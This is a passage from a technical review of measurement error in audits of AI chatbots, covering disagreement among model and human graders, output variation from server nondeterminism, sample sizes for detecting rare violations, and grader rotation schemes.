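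A more explicit rule does not always help. Boustanifar and Mansouri measured how specific the executives' answers were by telling the models to count names, dates, percentages and other specific items, then divide by the total number of words. Differences between calls explained only 4% of the variance in this measure.

The models failed at both steps. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. Some models reported about a tenth of the text's true length, and another reported more than twice the true length. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the correct word counts, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Auditors can avoid the word-count errors by using ordinary software to count the words.

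Other disagreements were over what counts as political risk. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave the call 0.75 for political risk. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave the call 0 because it did not count them as political risk.

Averaging the seven models' scores made the rankings of calls more dependable than the score levels. The generalizability coefficient for rankings averaged 0.84, while the corresponding coefficient for levels averaged 0.72. For the measure of uncertainty, the coefficients were 0.90 and 0.65. Averaging therefore helps less in a compliance audit, which usually depends on levels.

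### Why more test items do not help

The variance of an audit's average score splits among its sources in different proportions from the variance of single scores, as the AILuminate analysis in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, shows. In that analysis, three model graders judged each of 141 chatbot replies safe or unsafe. Messing calls the approach "total evaluation error" because it counts every stage of the measurement as a possible source of error.

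The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and graders disagreeing about particular items accounted for 16.7%. Another 12.4% came from graders responding differently to changes in the wording of the grading prompt, and 20.8% came from differences between items within the same hazard category.

These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's average score. To calculate them, Messing first divided each variance component by the number of levels in the average, as in the planning formula for a D study. The divisor was 3, the number of graders, for the offset component, but 3 × 141 = 423 for the grader-by-item component. The published shares imply that the grader-by-item component of a single score is about 54 times as large as the offset component.

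When two of these graders give opposite verdicts on one reply, the cause is more likely to be a disagreement about that particular reply, or noise in one of the scores, than a general difference in strictness. Differences in strictness become important in the average because they remain after disagreements over single replies mostly cancel out.

Conventional standard errors leave out the offsets. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items, which treats the choice of items as the only source of error. In Messing's safety application and another on political ideology, the formula gave standard errors 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. At those rates, a reported margin of ±2 percentage points should have been between ±4.3 and ±6.7.

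More items make the conventional figure smaller without reducing the uncertainty from the choice of grader. Suppose 6% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe, and the rates that different graders would report have a standard deviation of 3 points. An audit with one grader then has these standard errors:

| Items | Conventional formula | Including the choice of grader |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
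| 1,410 | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 14,100 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |

With 141 items the conventional figure is 44% too small. With 14,100 it is 93% too small, because the extra items only make the measurement of one grader's opinion more precise. Messing saw the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained the average for the full set of graders and prompts only 78% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

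The correction assumes that the audit's claim should hold for other graders too. For a fixed panel, Messing's intervals are too wide.

Repeated grading improved the precision of the average only slightly. Compared with one grader and one prompt wording, three graders and three wordings lowered the projected standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats gave only another 5% reduction, at 120 times the original cost. Repeats were more useful for finding which kinds of reply the graders scored inconsistently. The variance from repeat noise was 0.001 for replies giving specialised advice and 0.033 for replies about sex crimes. With yes/no labels, two gradings of the same reply would therefore conflict about 0.2% and 6.6% of the time, respectively.

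The three graders' combined share of the variance was 73%, and it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one of them, so the finding that graders account for most of the variance does not depend on a single unusual grader. Three graders are still a small sample, and the analysis cannot show which grader was right.

### People who grade twice

Haldar and Hockenmaier had no data on whether human graders also contradict themselves. They asked researchers to collect some, since it makes little sense to expect a model to be more consistent than the people whose labels serve as the standard. A few recent studies have collected such data.

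In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated pairs of AI responses for similarity on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity first, and a day later they rated similarity in meaning and in form separately. In each round, every person saw three of the pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between.

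| Rating | Same person, same score | Same person, within one point | Different people, within one point | Alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

People agreed with themselves more than with each other. The meaning rating had the most exact repeats and the lowest agreement between people, which would fit each person having a stable but personal idea of what counts as the same meaning. But with only 24 repeats per rating, the difference between 19 and 16 exact repeats could easily be chance. People may also have remembered their first answers, since the gap between repeats was short.

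Judges were less consistent in a study with a longer gap between gradings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten of them judged the same stored pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of cases where they had originally called that answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

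Agreement between any two of Qwen 3's conversation runs must have been between 61% and 74%, so these people were no more consistent than a mediocre model grader. The tasks differed, since the people chose the answer they would like to receive, while the model applied a rule. Even so, an auditor who relies on one human verdict per output has little reason to assume that the person would give the same verdict again.

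In a larger comparison, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators mark errors in translations, nearly all machine-generated. The translators then reviewed existing marks without knowing who had made them. For Chinese to English, they kept 81% of their own marks unchanged and 62% of other people's. For English to German, the figures were 83% and 67%.

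The reviewers could see the earlier marks, so they probably kept more of them than they would have made themselves. Riley and colleagues checked for this by planting false errors. The typical reviewer left about 10% of them unchanged, but one left 79%. Reviewers may therefore have kept some marks because they were already there.

When the translators reviewed their own work, they also found many errors they had missed, adding new marks equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German. After the reviews, separate groups of translators agreed more closely on which translations were better. For English to German, agreement rose from about 57% to about 65%. Part of the disagreement between people was therefore oversight, which more careful grading can reduce, but most of the disagreement remained after the reviews.

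People agree closely on some tasks. When nine people rated 300 AI responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Low agreement comes from the task and the rubric as well as the graders.

### Noise or a contested standard

Researchers usually average the scores of human graders who disagree, assuming that the errors cancel out. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, argue that this can erase real differences of opinion about what a good answer is. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs), which measure agreement between raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight rated qualities, below a common minimum of 0.40. They disagreed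 most about suicide and self-harm, where safety auditors most need an answer.

Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, with average gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach to treatment. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to cultural background. If the first rates a response 1 and the second rates it 5, averaging their ratings gives 3, the score for a mediocre response, though neither of them thinks it is mediocre.

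Earlier work supports the view that disagreement between graders can be informative. Jafari and colleagues cite research on language tasks in which disagreement often came from real ambiguity in the text. They also cite DICES, a collection of safety ratings in which graders' demographic backgrounds predicted how they disagreed. If an audit reports only the average of such ratings, readers can't tell which graders' standards the chatbot failed to meet.

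None of the psychiatrists rated the same response twice, however, so the study does not show how much of their disagreement over particular responses came from individual raters being inconsistent. The persistent differences in strictness are hard to explain that way, and the interviews make a clash of principles plausible. But people can also give a coherent account of a judgement they would not repeat a week later.

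A clearer standard may remove some disagreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians used a shared rubric to rate conversations about suicide risk, with check-ins after every 30 conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. This result is not directly comparable to the psychiatrists' because the task was different, but it suggests that experts can apply a common standard to a sensitive subject. The rubric may have worked by settling in advance some questions on which clinicians differ.

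It did not settle all of them. Of the clinicians' 229 disagreements, 63 were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, clinicians held sessions to align their ratings. The sessions helped, but disagreements persisted, and the clinicians found it hard to agree on how to balance approaches to safety.

Disagreement between experts can also make a common test of model graders easy to pass. A grader passes if it agrees with experts at least as often as they agree with each other. Two psychologists who compared chatbot transcripts for *EMPATH* (2026) agreed in only 47% of 17 comparisons, about what chance would produce. A model grader passed by agreeing with one of them 76% of the time and with the other 60%.

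Regrading can show whether a disagreement persists, but a persistent disagreement can come from bias rather than a difference in principle. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that model graders tend to favour outputs from their own model family and can prefer longer ones. These biases also persist across regrading, though they are not defensible grading standards.

Disagreement between models also does not show that people would find the text ambiguous. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked whether the calls that divided their seven models also divided analysts and investors. None of the five measures they used, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume, was significantly related to the models' disagreement. The models' confidence was not a useful guide to ambiguity either, because pairs of models agreed slightly less when both were confident. An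 auditor who wants to treat a split between graders as a dispute about the standard should therefore check the graders' reasons as well as whether they repeat their verdicts.

Even when experts disagree for principled reasons, a regulator still has to know whether the chatbot passed. The auditor therefore needs a rule for combining their verdicts, and this rule can matter more than any other choice in the audit. Suppose three experts grade 1,000 outputs, and each flags 100.

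| An output counts as a violation if | Experts flag the same 100 | Experts flag outputs independently |
|---|---|---|
| At least one expert flags it | 100 | 271 |
| At least two experts flag it | 100 | 28 |
| All three experts flag it | 100 | 1 |

The rule for combining the experts' labels matters only when the experts disagree, but then the same labels can yield a violation rate of 27% or 0.1%, depending on the rule. The choice of rule depends on what the standard is for. A regulator worried about suicide may treat one expert's objection as enough, while a company deciding whether to suspend a user's account may want all three experts to agree.

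The auditor should fix the rule before anyone sees the scores, to avoid choosing one that gives a convenient result. Zheng and colleagues found another reason to do so when they studied how model graders balance the interests of different travellers. When Gemini chose the weights again each time it scored a plan, the variance caused by rewording was 58% higher for groups of eight than for groups of two. With the same ratings of each traveller's satisfaction but equal weights fixed in advance, it was only 20% higher. But equal weights ignore that some travellers have stricter needs than others, so someone still has to decide whose needs should count for more, even if the scores are steadier.

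## Experiments that sample new outputs under fixed scoring

This design sends the same prompts many times and scores every output with one fixed rule, whereas regrading keeps the outputs the same and varies the grading. The rule can be an answer key, a set of software tests or a program that searches for a copyrighted passage. It always gives the same output the same score, so two outputs for the same prompt can get different scores only if the outputs themselves differ, because of random sampling or the system that runs the model.

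### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of benchmark scores into two parts. Prediction noise is another name for output variance. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and some questions are harder than others. If *A* is the score for one answer to question *x*,

Var(*A*) = Varₓ(E[*A* | *x*]) + Eₓ(Var[*A* | *x*])

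The first term on the right is the data noise, the variance between the questions' expected scores. The second is the prediction noise, the average variance between answers to the same question. They correspond to σ²(*P*) and σ²(*O*) in generalizability theory.

Rerunning a benchmark reveals only prediction noise. Suppose one model always answers the same 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another always answers the same 52 correctly. Every rerun will show the same two-point lead. But a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about five points, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

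Wang recommends paired comparison, which tests two models on the same questions and analyses the difference between their scores on each question. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels out, but the prediction noise remains because each model's answers vary independently.

Wang applied this method to more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of scored answers. For MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data included about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. Paired prediction noise was typically larger than paired data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise.

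Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison between models much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The relative size of prediction noise and data noise depends on temperature. On another programming benchmark, prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2.

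An audit of a single system does not benefit from pairing. Wang found that a beta distribution fits the spread of question difficulty well, which implies that data noise and prediction noise each make up half of one model's variance. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the split may differ in safety audits, where many prompts never produce a violation.

### Estimating output variance from a few draws

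An auditor can estimate both parts by drawing *K* outputs for each prompt. Let *v* be the variance of the *K* scores for one prompt, dividing by *K*, averaged over all prompts. Let *m* be the variance between the prompts' average scores. Wang's estimators are

output variance = *v* + *v* / (*K* − 1)

variance between prompts = *m* − *v* / (*K* − 1)

The correction *v* / (*K* − 1) raises the estimate of output variance and lowers the estimate of variance between prompts by the same amount. Without it, the output variance would be too small because each prompt's scores lie closer to their own average than to the prompt's true rate, and the variance between prompts would be too large because chance makes the averages differ even when the true rates are equal.

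Suppose an auditor sends each of 100 prompts to a model twice. Both outputs break the rule for 10 prompts, one output does for another 10, and neither does for the other 80. The violation rate is 15%. The average variance within a prompt, *v*, is 0.025, and the variance of the prompt means, *m*, is 0.1025. The corrected estimates are 0.05 for output variance and 0.0775 for variance between prompts. Without the correction, the auditor would report only half the output variance.

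Adding prompts does not remove this bias. When Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data, the uncorrected estimate of paired data noise had an error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Some evaluators instead rerun the whole test a few times and calculate the variance of the total scores. This discards the information about individual questions. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the estimate from question-level scores.

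The output variance shows how large a gap between two audits could arise by chance. Suppose a second auditor sends the same 100 prompts twice each to the same system, with the same scoring rule and set-up. The gap between the two violation rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.05 / 200), or 2.2 percentage points, so an eight-point gap would need an explanation other than chance. If the second auditor wrote 100 new prompts of the same kind, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and an eight-point gap could plausibly be chance.

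### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

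The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chip adds four numbers. With one request in the batch, two parts of the chip share the sum and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each part has enough work to handle whole sums, so it calculates ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

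The resulting differences in token scores are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a question for which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software chose a different word and generated the rest of the text from there.

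Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab argues that threads are not the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave identical results every time. It instead attributes the changing order to batch size, which varies with traffic from other users that an auditor cannot see or control. When the lab used batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

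Hardware also affects the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, compared with zero for 32-bit numbers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation with BF16 was 1.04 points, partly because each problem counts for less in a larger test.

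Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three types of Nvidia chip in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. The generated text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Llama 3.2's standard template inserts the current date into the system prompt, so runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ between chips, which looked like hardware noise. Auditors should therefore store the full text that the model receives, including anything the software adds.

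### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant calculations were slow at first. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request for deterministic output to a batch of ten ordinary requests cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. This may explain why operators mostly used such modes for debugging and verification.

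Later methods have made deterministic generation faster. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast standard calculations but fill every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests while the model generates text. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculations and 32.6 with their method. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown further by fixing only the choices that depend on the batch. After tuning for the expected traffic, its system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

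With that overhead, a provider could reasonably offer deterministic serving to auditors. A second auditor could then reproduce a disputed output exactly, even one sampled at a higher temperature. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers sampled at temperature 1, using the same random seeds but different batches, and all 512 matched. Outputs are guaranteed to match only with the same model, hardware and settings, and an auditor who uses a closed model through an API cannot turn on deterministic serving.

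If users receive sampled outputs, auditors need repeated sampling to estimate how often users would see a violation. Deterministic serving gives auditors only a single reproducible output, which is not enough to estimate that rate.

### Refusals that flip between runs

Wording changes far more often than the verdict does. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the same 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, using standard software at temperature 0. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balanced.

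*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found a similar pattern in refusals. When it repeated runs at temperature 0, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical. The refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and these changes also nearly cancelled out in the totals. Two auditors could therefore publish similar refusal rates and still disagree about whether the model refused a particular request.

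Sampling at higher temperatures makes single verdicts less dependable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the verdict on one response with the majority verdict on five. The two matched for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. At temperature 1, even the majority verdict on three responses matched the five-response majority only 94.8% of the time.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Two audits of copyright compliance are therefore more likely to conflict by chance than two audits of self-harm responses. However, graders can still disagree about stable outputs, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did about self-harm.

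Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also fail in some runs and not in others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) counts an agent as having failed a test case if at least one of several runs ends in an unsafe action. Adding runs can't lower the number of failed cases under this definition, but the number rose with each added run for every model, which shows that some failures had not appeared in the earlier runs.

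*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) found more stability when it ran 60 attacks on an agent three times. The total number of successful attacks stayed fairly steady, and the count changed by at most one in 27 of the 30 risk categories. But the categories averaged only two cases each, which left little room for larger changes. The two results are compatible, because the total can stay the same while different attacks succeed in each run.

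### Looking for a rare violation

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 5% of its responses to a certain prompt, and every response is scored correctly. If two auditors each send the prompt once, they reach opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%. Usually both see a compliant response and wrongly conclude that the chatbot follows the rule.

If a prompt produces a violation in 5% of responses, an auditor who sends it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing one. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one, the auditor needs 59 responses, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

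| Draws per auditor | Chance that an auditor sees no violation | Chance that only one of two auditors sees a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 35% |
| 14 | 49% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 46% |
| 59 | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Moderate repetition makes conflicting reports more likely. If the violation rate is 5% and the auditors take one draw each, they usually agree because both miss the violation. With 14 draws, each has about an even chance of finding it, so about half the time one reports a violation and the other does not. Reporting counts removes the conflict, because one violation in 14 draws and none in 14 are both compatible with a 5% rate.

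An auditor who sees no violations should report the highest violation rate that is still plausible. With 95% confidence, 20 clean responses rule out only rates above about 14%, and 59 rule out rates above about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean responses, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

Finding a violation also takes fewer draws than measuring how often it occurs. With 59 draws and a true rate of 5%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

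These calculations assume that the draws are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption but warns that server conditions may make responses more alike, so the calculated uncertainty may be too small. In the extreme case of deterministic serving at temperature 0, 59 requests with the same prompt all produce the same response and provide no more information than one.

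### Why more draws do not replace more prompts

A violation rate of 5% across 100 prompts could mean that each prompt produces a violation 5% of the time, or that five prompts always produce one and the other 95 never do. Sending one randomly chosen prompt 59 times will probably reveal the problem in the first case, but has only a 5% chance of revealing it in the second. Sending each of the 100 prompts once finds about five violations in either case.

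Using more prompts also gives a more precise overall rate. With the earlier estimates of 0.0775 for the variance between prompts and 0.05 for output variance, an auditor who collects 200 outputs by sending 200 prompts once each gets a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Sending 20 prompts ten times each gives 6.4 points, because repeating a prompt reduces only the uncertainty from output variance. The auditor can send a subset of the prompts twice to estimate output variance.

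Repeats matter more when the conclusion is about particular prompts, as when a regulator asks whether a chatbot ever gives a certain dangerous instruction. They also help when an auditor compares two systems on the same prompts, where Wang found that prediction noise usually dominates.

Auditors need several wordings even for a single question. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten survey questions about values. They repeated one version of the instructions ten times and also tried 30 versions that differed in tone and phrasing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they ran with deterministic settings, gave the same answer to all ten repeats of every question. Across the 30 versions, however, its answers about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale, which repeating one version would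 not have revealed.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that kept the correct answer the same, such as adding typos or extra spaces, or rewording them. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of a model's variance in correctness. But the study ran each version only once, so some of that share may have come from randomness in the model's outputs. Running each version several times would separate this randomness from the effect of the changes.

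### Errors in the scoring rule and changes over time

A fixed scoring rule can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a program searches for exact copies of a copyrighted passage and misses every copy in which the chatbot changed a word. If half the violations contain such changes, a true rate of 10% will be measured as 5%, no matter how many outputs the auditor samples. The auditor can detect the error by having people read a random sample of the outputs that the program did not flag.

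If a model grader does the scoring, inconsistency in its labels can look like variation in the outputs. Larsen found 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same response five times at temperature 0. The model grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of them. The grader therefore caused the label changes for at least nine of the 81 prompts whose labels changed at temperature 0. Scoring identical texts only once and reusing the label would remove this noise, but not the noise in scores for texts that differ slightly.

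If an auditor collects half of the sampled outputs in May and half in July, and the provider updates the model in June, the estimated output variance will include version drift. Nguyen and Ahmad noted this risk for the models they accessed through APIs, but found no sign of drift when they compared the models' first answers with later ones.

Collecting every draw within a few minutes reduces the risk of drift, but the draws then share similar server conditions and may vary less than usual. An auditor can balance these risks by sending the full set of prompts in several sessions over a day or two, in random order, and recording the time of each response. The auditor can then compare variation within sessions with variation between them. If the results shift between sessions, the auditor should not treat all the draws as coming from one unchanged system.

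## Experiments that vary outputs and graders together

To compare output variance with grading variance on the same scale, a study needs several outputs per prompt and more than one grading of each output. Two studies from 2026 collected such data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to the choice of grader. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores varied more between outputs than between gradings for all three products tested.

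### Five models that grade one another

Zhu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. Five models answered every question ten times, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. Each model therefore received 4,000 scores (80 questions × 10 answers × 5 graders). The columns below show the average score from each grader.

| Answering model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All five |
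|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Qwen comes last on the panel's average but ties for first in its own grading. Zhu and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. It could also be because Qwen gives every model nearly the same score. Its averages for the five models ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02, each with a margin of error of at least 0.15. A grader that gives nearly everything an 8 will look generous to weak models, including itself, and harsh to strong ones.

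GPT-5.2 is a clearer case of self-preference. It scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while all four other graders scored Gemini higher.

The statistical model has fewer terms than the full one from generalizability theory:

*X* = μ + *P* + *O* + *G* + *R*

Here μ is the average score the five-grader panel would give, *P* is the effect of the question, *O* the effect of the output and *G* the grader's offset from the panel. The residual *R* contains everything else. Zhu and colleagues fitted the model separately for each answering model, so *G* measures how lenient a grader is towards that model in particular. The estimated variances for a single score were as follows.

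| Component | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Output | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grader offset | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

The residual combines a grader's extra strictness on certain questions, its extra strictness on certain outputs, and repeat noise. The last two cannot be separated because each grader scored each output only once. The graders ran at temperature 0 or the nearest available setting, so repeat noise is probably the smaller of the two.

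Zhu and colleagues set the negative estimates of output variance for Gemini and Claude to zero, and interpret them as showing that this variance was negligible compared with the residual noise. But their method biases these estimates downward. It subtracts the residual mean square from the variation between outputs for the same question, then divides by five. When a grader marks all the outputs for one question unusually strictly, the residual rises but the differences between those outputs don't change, so the subtraction removes too much. If such strictness contributed 0.4 to Claude's residual of 0.830, the estimate of Claude's output variance would be about 0.08 too low, which is as large as the estimate for GPT. The study has ten outputs per question, which is enough to estimate this effect, but the published model omits it.

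### More outputs or more graders

For the average score, Zhu and colleagues divide each component by the number of levels it averages over, with one change to the usual planning formula. If *n*g graders come from a panel of *N*, the offsets contribute

σ²(*G*)/*n*g × (*N* − *n*g)/(*N* − 1)

The second factor is 1 for a single grader and 0 for the whole panel, because offsets measured from the panel's average must add up to zero. For Qwen's average over the 80 questions, the variances are:

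| Design | Question | Output | Offset | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, one grader | 0.0191 | 0.0033 | 0.9465 | 0.0186 | 0.988 |
| Ten outputs, one grader | 0.0191 | 0.0003 | 0.9465 | 0.0019 | 0.968 |
| One output, all five graders | 0.0191 | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.0037 | 0.026 |

Using all five graders lowers the variance by 97%, which reduces the standard error from 0.99 points to 0.16. Collecting ten times as many outputs instead lowers the variance by 2% and takes twice as many grading calls.

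The 0.16 figure applies only to a claim about these five graders. If they represent a larger pool of possible graders, the offset term is about 0.24 instead of zero, which raises the total variance to about 0.26 and the standard error to 0.51 points. This standard error is rough, because five graders are too few to estimate precisely how much graders in general differ. Kishore had the same problem with three graders.

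### Rotating the graders

An auditor who can make five grading calls per question could have five different graders score the same output, or could collect five outputs and give each to a different grader. The second option is the rotation that Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge.

In both plans every grader scores equally often, so the graders' offsets cancel. But when five graders score one output, an unusually bad output lowers all five scores, and averaging them doesn't remove the effect. With five outputs, the good and bad ones partly balance out. The auditor could also pick a grader at random for each new output, but then some graders would score more often than others and their offsets would not cancel exactly.

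With *B* grading calls for each of *n* questions, and leaving out the question term, which is the same in every plan, the variances are

all five graders on each output: [5σ²(*O*) + σ²(*R*)] / (*nB*)

random grader for each output: [σ²(*O*) + σ²(*G*) + σ²(*R*)] / (*nB*)

rotation: [σ²(*O*) + σ²(*R*)] / (*nB*)

Rotation can never have a higher variance than the other two. For Qwen, with 80 questions and five calls each, the variance is 0.0044 with rotation, compared with 0.0070 and 0.0067 for the others. Zhu and colleagues checked the formulas by drawing 5,000 subsamples from their full data. Switching from random graders to rotation cut the variance by about 27% to 40%, depending on the model.

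They also counted how often each plan put a different model first from the full panel.

| Plan | Five calls per question | Fifty calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| Random grader for each output | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five graders on each output | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

The row for one grader hardly changes because extra outputs do not change the grader's offset. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, since Gemini and GPT are only 0.03 points apart on the panel's average and swapping them is a small mistake.

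The advantage of rotation over using all five graders is also smaller than the formulas suggest. With the question term included, Qwen's variance falls only from 0.0262 to 0.0235. The budget also counts only grading calls, but rotation needs five outputs per question where the other plan needs one. This matters when an output is a long conversation or an hour of work by an agent. For a model whose outputs hardly vary, the two plans are equally precise, but rotation still requires generating more outputs.

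Rotation is most useful when the auditor can make only one call per question. Each of the five graders then scores 16 of the 80 questions. Qwen's variance is about 0.041, compared with 0.988 for one grader with the same number of calls. The auditor has to shuffle the questions first, in case their order has a pattern that matches the rotation. Otherwise, if every fifth question were hard, the same grader would score all the hard ones.

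But with rotation, each output gets only one score, so the auditor cannot check whether graders disagree about it. Zhu and colleagues could compare the plans only because every grader had first scored every output.

### Agreement with the panel is not accuracy

Cancelling the offsets recovers the panel's average, which still contains any error that all five graders share.

The average also depends on which graders are on the panel. Gemini leads GPT by 0.03 points with five graders, but the two tie at 8.47 without Gemini's own grades. Removing Qwen as a grader doesn't change the order, but it widens the gap between the best and worst models from 1.6 points to 2.0, because Qwen's near-constant scores had brought the averages closer together.

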